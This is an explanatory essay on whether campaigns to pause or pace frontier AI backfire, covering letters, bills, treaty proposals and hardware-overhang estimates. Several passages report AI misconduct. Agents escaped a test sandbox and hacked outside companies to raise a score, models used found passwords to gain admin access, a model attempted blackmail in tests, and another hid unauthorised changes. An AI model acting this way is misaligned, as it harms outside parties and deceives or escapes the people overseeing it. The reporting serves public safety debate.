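# Do calls to pause or slow frontier AI strengthen what they oppose?

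## What is being asked for, and what backfiring would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that lead it. Since 2023, scientists, politicians and employees of these companies have asked for that work to stop or slow down, and in the autumn of 2026 some of the companies' chief executives joined them. They fear a transition to very powerful AI that is too fast, careless or beyond anyone's control. Critics reply that the campaigns, or the pauses they ask for, make such a transition more likely. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, for example, argued in a 2023 essay that a pause would probably backfire.

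Companies train and run frontier models on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that AI requires. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for it. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing top human experts at almost everything.

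A pause is a fixed-term or open-ended halt to training AI models more capable than existing ones. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while its rivals continue. In a coordinated pause, all the leading developers or countries stop, and each can check that the others have stopped. Pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping their growth. A call is public advocacy for a pause or pacing, not the policy itself.

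### The calls, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the number of signers at more than 30,000. Research could continue and products already on the market could stay there, the staff explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They suggested drawing the line by the amount of computation in a training run.
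- October 2025. Scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders signed a letter for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable, as Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported.
- March 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders went after compute. Under his draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), nobody could build new data centres until Congress had passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers.
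- July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in the wording of MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request.
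- 3 September 2026. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements to the same end. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.
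- September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones in. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once.
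- November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. It includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.
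- 30 November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers accept evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and demonstrate safeguards before crossing each threshold of capability. Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

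Only some of these people want AI development to stop. The 2023 signers wanted a six-month pause. Sanders and Casar want a halt until a regulator exists, and a permanent one for superintelligence. The employees who spoke out in July 2026 asked for a way to slow or stop development, but left open whether it should be used. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Altman made the same distinction in September, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, saying that pacing means giving up some speed without stopping.

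The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China does not join, and that Amodei, in his refusal, does not say whether he would support one that included every relevant party. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, left the same question open in a remark that Axios quoted in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is an argument against a unilateral pause, and it applies to a coordinated one only if we assume that nobody can achieve it.

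The word superintelligence means different things in different calls. The October 2025 letter was about what Nolan describes as a hypothetical technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower threshold, including any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that may already cover models on sale.

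So an argument that defeats one of these proposals may not apply to another. Even if a six-month halt would let rivals catch up, a 60-day wait between model generations might not. A dispute over who enforces a federal ban has little bearing on OpenAI's plan, which, as Diario TI noted, doesn't specify an enforcer.

### What the callers want to avoid

People who call for a pause or slowdown agree more on what they oppose than on what they are asking for. That agreement matters because a call backfires only if it brings about what its supporters were trying to prevent.

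The first of these is a sudden jump in capability. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and that this loop could outrun people's ability to understand and control the result. Another is careless building. The 2023 open letter, quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, described labs "locked in an out-of-control race", and in 2026 OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards.

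Sanders objects above all to unaccountable companies and a future "in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Altman, who runs one of those companies, also considers the concentration of power in one firm or country one of the two great dangers. The other is that people lose control of AI altogether. Those calling for a pause or slowdown can cite OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training in response, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

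Concern about military control is less prominent in the pause and pacing texts and comes mainly from a neighbouring campaign by Google and OpenAI employees. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they protested against government pressure on AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Many people who want a pause would still count it as a defeat if frontier AI came under a defence ministry's control.

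### Three claims about backfire

People who say that calls for a pause backfire may mean any of three things. The first is that the call does harm by itself, even if no company or government ever acts on it. The second is that the call leads, through politics, to a flawed pause with loopholes, poor timing or weak enforcement, and that this pause does harm. The third is that even a pause designed exactly as advocates want would leave the world worse off.

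A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the others. Someone might think a verified worldwide pause would be excellent and still think that campaigning for it now only hardens the opposition. Someone else might think the campaign is harmless, expect it to fail, and be glad, because a pause would waste time that safety researchers need with stronger models. Evidence about the call comes from polls and lobbying, while evidence about a flawed pause comes from how rules are drafted and enforced. Whether a well-made pause would backfire depends largely on technical matters, such as how fast chips and algorithms improve while nobody trains a larger model.

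Each claim is a comparison with what would have happened without the call, and loose versions of the argument tend to get this comparison wrong. If AI companies spend heavily against regulation in the year after a campaign, that counts against the campaign only to the extent that they would have spent less without it. Similarly, a rival country that closes the gap during a pause may have been closing it anyway. Defenders of the calls rely heavily on this point. In their view, the course without a call is already an uncontrolled race, so a bad outcome after a call may still be better than the outcome without one.

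Invented numbers show how the claims combine. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a well-made pause from 2 to 5 percent and the chance of a flawed one from 10 to 20 percent. Suppose also that the well-made pause has a value of +10 and the flawed one a value of −2, relative to no pause. The campaign then gains 0.3 in expected value from the first change and loses 0.2 from the second, a net gain of 0.1. If it also does more than 0.1 of harm through polarisation and lost goodwill, it has backfired, even though the pause it asked for would have been very good. If the flawed pause had a value of −1 instead, that harm would have to exceed 0.2 for the campaign to backfire. Much of the disagreement is over numbers like these, which nobody has measured.

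### Bostrom's list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, listed fourteen ways in which a pause, or efforts to bring one about, could go wrong. His choice to weigh only the interests of people now alive influences the list. Delay harms them because they go on dying of disease and old age. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching at once then lengthens the average life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, so even a risk just short of 97 percent would be worth taking. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and a reader who gives them weight will see much less harm in delay. His more detailed models often favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

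Bostrom does not sort his fourteen items, but they fall fairly naturally under the three claims.

Four of the ways a call to pause or slow AI could backfire require only the call itself, whether or not it succeeds. First, people ignore the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave the warnings lose credibility. Second, the push for a pause draws attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensifies competition between states. Third, agitation radicalises some people, a few of them to violence, and polarises opinion until institutions can no longer pass nuanced safety policy. Fourth, AI companies and their allies unite in response, play down the risks and sideline the researchers who study them.

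Bostrom concedes that a failed call may also do good. It may bring more money for AI safety work, which looks moderate beside a pause, or prompt governments and companies to prepare more seriously for what is coming. These benefits, like the four harms, come from the attention and reaction a call provokes, so it would be odd to count only the harms.

Another five depend on a pause, or a set of rules, that falls short of what advocates want:

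- The pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse a later one that would have helped.
- The call produces badly designed regulation, and box-ticking crowds out real work on risk.
- Development moves underground, or to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states.
- An exemption for national security pushes the work from civilian into military hands.
- An international agreement leads some parties to cheat, or to accuse one another of cheating, and conflict follows.

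Whether a six-month pause counts as flawed may depend on when it happens. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, but he argues for slowing down in 2026 because current models can teach them a lot about those dangers.

The last five risks would apply even to a careful pause. A pause could bring recession and a gloomier politics in which groups fight over a fixed stock of resources. The world would face the dangers of existing AI, and dangers unrelated to AI, for longer without the help of better AI. Enforcing the pause could require a control apparatus that pushes society toward totalitarianism. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving, creating an overhang of unused chips and methods that allows an abrupt leap when the pause ends. The pause might also never end, in which case the promised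 benefits would never come.

Advocates can design their proposals to avoid some of these dangers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. A ban that broad would leave a much smaller overhang, but it would need far more policing and be harder to lift, which would make two of Bostrom's other dangers worse.

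Bostrom judges the ways of backfiring "many and quite plausible". He gives no probabilities and doesn't estimate how much worse than the present course any of them would be, so his list identifies what needs checking but settles very little. The item about lost credibility already looks doubtful. Three years after the first big letter, the heads of the leading labs were themselves asking for pacing. The letter may have had nothing to do with that, but their request would be surprising if the people behind the letter had been widely ridiculed.

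### Three kinds of pause

How many of these dangers apply depends on who does the pausing. Bostrom separates three cases.

A company that is ahead when the decisive capability arrives can use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator or enforcement and ends by itself once a competitor catches up. But the pause can last only as long as the lead, and he reckons that any current lead is a few months and that nobody can be sure who holds it. The nearest examples so far are small. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI.

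A moratorium imposed by a government can last longer, but it also brings in more of the dangers on the list, such as bureaucracy, a shift to military work, and leaders who use AI to seize power at home. Bostrom adds that a moratorium officials adopt on practical grounds is less likely to become permanent than one a mass movement wins by making the idea of superintelligence shameful. Sanders and Casar, with their talk of oligarchs and their permanent ban, are closer to the second. Rules that allow development once a system meets a safety standard might in theory work better than a moratorium, but Bostrom doubts that anyone can write the standard precisely enough.

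States can also agree on an international ban. If it covers all new frontier systems and inspectors can verify it, work cannot continue under a national security exemption, which removes some of the military danger. But the ban is also more likely to become permanent, because development continues nowhere, and the enforcement regime might itself become oppressive. If enforcement is loose, work continues only in covert programmes and in the states least willing to cooperate. Bostrom sees more promise in a narrower agreement. If American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced when dangerous systems come within reach, the two sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle.

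## How caution is supposed to prevent loss of control

Bostrom weighs the dangers of a pause against a present course that could give people now alive much longer lives. Many people who campaign for a pause expect the present course to end in disaster, so the dangers of a pause seem smaller to them by comparison. They think calls for a pause will make voters and officials worry about AI, and that this worry will lead to a law or treaty that will give researchers time to learn how to keep very capable AI under control.

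The case rests on four premises:

- Nobody can yet reliably align AI systems much smarter than people.
- AI now speeds up AI research, so the time left to learn how is shrinking.
- Nobody could undo a serious mistake with such a system.
- If people lose control of it, the company or country that built it gains nothing by having been first.

If all four are true, carrying on as now is the dangerous choice, and critics have to measure any backfire against it.

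How much harm a backfire can do depends on how dangerous the present course already is. If the chance of catastrophe is 95 percent, a campaign that backfires can add at most 5 percentage points, while a successful one could reduce the risk a great deal. If the chance is 10 percent, a clumsy campaign could multiply it several times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance is enough to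 justify stopping, since governments demand strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters, for example in the nuclear industry.

### How well the premises hold up

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give reasons for thinking alignment is hard. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numerical weights set during training, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell from those weights why a model did something, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have also failed at easier tasks. Users can still talk models into producing material that developers try to block, and models exploit loopholes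 in their assignments and lie to users.

This evidence shows that present methods fall short even on systems weaker than people, though it doesn't prove that the harder problem has no solution. The four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also show this shortfall. Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the open internet. In one case, an early model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collect more credentials and read someone's personal information, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The incidents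 are therefore evidence of recklessness in pursuit of a task, which falls short of the deliberate takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

They also bear on whether people could undo a mistake. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, among transcripts that an earlier search of about 141,000 had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It could still notify the affected parties and repair its procedures seven months later because the model was too weak to do lasting damage. Advocates of caution fear the same delay with a system that could entrench itself within days, though this is an extrapolation that nobody can test safely.

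The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is much better than it was a year ago. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR concludes, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from using AI in the research. On a combined index of benchmarks, the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this.

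It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR gave little weight to the higher estimates from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

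Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement with an outside examiner gives those conclusions some weight, especially since METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

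If AI capabilities advance twice as fast, safety researchers have half as many months before any given capability arrives. AI may speed up their work too, but probably by less. METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, and it is hard to specify a test for whether a very capable model has the goals its developers wanted.

The premise that nobody wins a race to superintelligence rests more on logic than on evidence. If a misaligned superintelligence would disempower its makers along with everyone else, a government has no reason to build it first and good reason to stop others from building it. But this follows only if alignment fails, so a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control will still want to build superintelligence first.

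### Stop first, then negotiate

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 1 December 2026) explains how the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would act on these premises. The group thinks AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators should then try very hard to agree an international slowdown. The group would resume development only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens. Even then, it thinks development should go as slowly as the United States can manage without losing to China, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down as well.

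Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to solve alignment. The AI Futures Project thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down in one country can't provide enough time. Amodei says little about international coordination, and Lifland infers that he thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough. A slowdown of many years would delay AI's benefits for little added safety if Amodei is right about how hard alignment is, but his plan would leave too little time to solve it if he is wrong.

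They also disagree about the means. Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which doesn't require deciding whether a given model is safe. It also supports a government power to block models, but expects disputes over how to use it because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle that question.

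Lifland names two possible models for the international deal, including the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed limiting training worldwide, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft gives more detail on what states would ban and how they would detect violations. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other. The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

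| Activity | Rule | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | Inspectors at data centres, later perhaps tamper-resistant devices on the chips |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Inspectors confirm that developers use only approved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed | None |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities | Supply-chain records, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers, challenge inspections |
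| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would make cheating easier | Banned, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars | Interviews with researchers, whistleblowers, intelligence |

People could keep using existing models, but the limit on new ones is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the threshold for the ban.

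The limit on chips fits the limit on training fairly well, because a hidden cluster just under the chip limit couldn't break the training ban quickly. Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. They could pass 10²², where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week.

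Scher and colleagues know that most readers will dislike their proposed ban on research, but they argue that limits on computing power would weaken without it. Better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. After four years, the need would fall by a factor of 81, and a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Some advances also come in jumps. One estimate they cite is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress. They think a research ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field.

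States that openly broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other efforts to disrupt their AI projects. The restrictions could last decades, until alignment researchers had, for example, a record of solving alignment problems over many years and a consensus that their methods work.

### Why advocates don't want to wait

Advocates of a pause often hear that they should wait until the danger is clearer. Some reply that public support takes time to build. People warm to an idea as they become familiar with it, legislators need draft bills, and diplomats need years to negotiate, so anyone who wants a halt in 2028 has to call for it well before then.

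There is also a technical reason to act soon. Scher and colleagues want training to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which is much more intrusive. They also want it to stop before AI can automate a substantial part of AI research, since such AI could find better algorithms even without new chips. METR reports that people still direct the research at Anthropic and AI mostly assists them, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then. A treaty signed two or three years later may need inspections that they had hoped to avoid.

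Many people who reject a pause propose transparency and outside audits instead. Advocates of a pause answer that these can reveal a danger without settling what to do about it. If auditors conclude that only a worldwide halt would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, someone still has to bring it about, with less time left. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. By then, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give adequate assurance about risk. Amodei defends that change as necessary flexibility in a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

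This objection is strong against plans that consist only of disclosure and audits, but weaker against Amodei's November proposals, which would give the government the power to halt a training run. It is uncertain whether officials would use that power against a leading company when the evidence is disputed.

### Control without a halt

Amodei accepts that the dangers are serious but rejects a halt. In the essay that thezvi quotes, he argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". On this view, alignment is like aviation safety, in which engineers test, monitor, find faults and add layers of protection rather than having to solve the whole problem before the first flight.

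Amodei also has a theory, which he calls a race to the top, of how one careful company changes the others. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of it. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works far better when the careful company is at the frontier, which is his reason for staying there. As evidence of good faith, he lists decisions that cost Anthropic money. It had powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, while selected partners used them to strengthen their defences. Its filters against biological weapons are also so strict that competitors advertise their own as more permissive.

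Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the full engineering case. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe. No single layer has to be perfect, but the report lists substantial limitations: models may hide more than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and they may recognise tests more often than researchers realise.

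Engineers can point to progress. In a 2025 test set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, but several later models never did after Anthropic changed its training, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that knowledge of the test might have influenced the result. Researchers also found new faults. In one simulated research task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and concealed them in 11. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* from the Japanese outlet ITmedia.

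In October, two METR researchers and METR's founder published a review of Anthropic's risk assessment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it made no cuts. The result is awkward for the engineering view because limited capability is the most important protection today, and Anthropic is increasing its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before.

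thezvi calls Amodei's position an "operational excellence" theory of alignment and grants that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. His complaint is that Amodei doesn't explain why the same should hold for much more capable ones, or how Anthropic would notice if it didn't. Amodei has promised to stop if he ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Without a test that would change his mind, outsiders have no way to tell how much that promise is worth.

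### From worry to safety

The premises give good reason to think the present course is dangerous. Whether campaigning for a pause or slowdown would reduce that danger depends on each step between the campaign and the finished safety research.

Worry about AI has grown. Amodei said in the autumn that his June proposal to let the government block model releases had been at or beyond the edge of acceptable opinion, and that the edge had since moved. Campaigning was not the only cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes Amodei's call for a slowdown as a response to that year's hacking incidents, and thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, traces the wider shift to employees who resigned in protest. Earlier warnings may have prepared people to take these events seriously, though nobody has measured by how much.

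A law that slows AI development would gain some time, but not much unless the law is severe. Lifland modelled several such measures and estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Anthropic has also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before each new model can be used for AI research. This would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks if it lasted throughout takeoff. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, even assuming, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American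 pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. Only a worldwide agreement would meet the AI Futures Project's own standard of a delay of many years.

Researchers would then have to use the time to make AI safer, and nobody knows how quickly they could. AI companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, which would make a short pause more useful. Scher and colleagues see this plan as circular, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to be given it. Anthropic warns in its securities filing that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they help with, IBTimes UK reports. Careless organisations can also waste the time. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and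 resigned in the autumn of 2026, believes that the companies are not nearly careful enough and that specific rules or new laws won't fix this without a change of culture. Still, a worldwide halt would protect people for as long as it lasted, even if the research went slowly, though it would then have to last longer and would be costlier and harder to maintain.

The step from worry to a treaty looks weakest. Ordinary politics could produce a short domestic law, but that would gain only months. An agreement that gains years needs at least the American and Chinese governments, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and they expect leaders to act once they understand the risk. So far there is little evidence for that expectation. President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a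 voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express, and a voluntary slowdown would require far less of a government than the draft agreement. The belief that the race has a winner would have to change. Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't makes sense only to someone who holds that belief.

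## Would AI advance faster after a pause than without one?

A domestic law might delay AI by months and a treaty by years, but almost every proposed pause eventually ends. Critics argue that AI would then catch up quickly, leaving people less time to react than if nobody had paused. They attribute this to the overhang of unused chips and methods that Bostrom includes in his list.

The argument goes like this:

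1. A rule stops companies from training models more capable than the ones they have.
2. The rule leaves alone most of what makes AI better, so engineers keep designing faster chips, builders keep finishing data centres, and researchers keep finding more efficient methods.
3. Each month, the model that a company could train moves further ahead of the best model it may train.
4. The rule ends, companies use everything they have stored up, and several years of progress arrive at once.

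Belrose argues in a 2023 essay that the jump would be dangerous because engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt and need to find and correct its faults. If each new model is only a little stronger than the last, developers can do that, and they can use the previous, well-tested model to help check the new one. After a large jump, they would have experience only with much weaker systems. Belrose thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden advances like this. On that view, the harm from a badly ended pause could outweigh the benefit of the extra safety research.

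An overhang could make AI advance faster after a pause, but when the pause ends, AI is still behind where it would otherwise have been, and a company can at best close the gap. The overhang therefore doesn't bring superintelligence forward. It can, however, use up some of the time the pause gained and squeeze the most dangerous stretch of development into fewer months.

### How much better the chips would get

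Belrose's calculation uses price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys. For the graphics chips used in AI, it doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, four doublings in ten years would make AI systems 16 times faster, and eight in twenty years would make them 256 times faster. The calculation assumes that hardware research continues throughout the pause and that governments lift the ban abruptly. Belrose considers both likely, because chips have too many other uses for governments to stop their development easily, and a pause would probably end through a political fight rather than a careful phase-out.

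Chips now improve faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that their performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3 years).

| Length of pause | Gain at Belrose's rate | Gain at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.22 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 7 times |
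| 10 years | 16 times | 54 times |

Better chips alone would add little overhang during a short pause. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, gives overhang as a reason to reject the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted, because progress would come in one giant jump instead of gradually. But a 22 percent gain is not a giant jump, and the industry has already absorbed a larger one. Chips bought in 2025 gave on average 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The overhang argument is much stronger for a pause of five or ten years.

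Hardware price-performance is easily confused with larger figures that also reflect spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. These figures include growth that comes from buyers ordering more chips and companies linking more of them together and running them for longer. If a company resumed after a year's pause with the training run it would have reached anyway, its training compute would jump about fivefold, and better price-performance would account for a factor of only 1.5.

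Much of the spending would continue for the first year or so of a pause. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites already under construction would open during the pause or soon after it. After that first year or so, a company barred from training bigger models would have less reason to order more chips, although it would still need them to serve customers with its existing models. A long pause might therefore slow the build-up of hardware even if no law restricts it, and Belrose's calculation leaves this out. Sanders's draft data-centre moratorium would stop new sites directly, but engineers could still design better chips for use afterwards.

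### How much better the methods would get

Better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year, close to the factor of three that Scher and colleagues use. If that rate held through a pause, a year of new methods would add more than twice as much as a year of better chips. Combined with normal growth in training compute, those methods would let a company make an ordinary year's progress all at once, with a training run equivalent to one using about 17 times the compute of its last.

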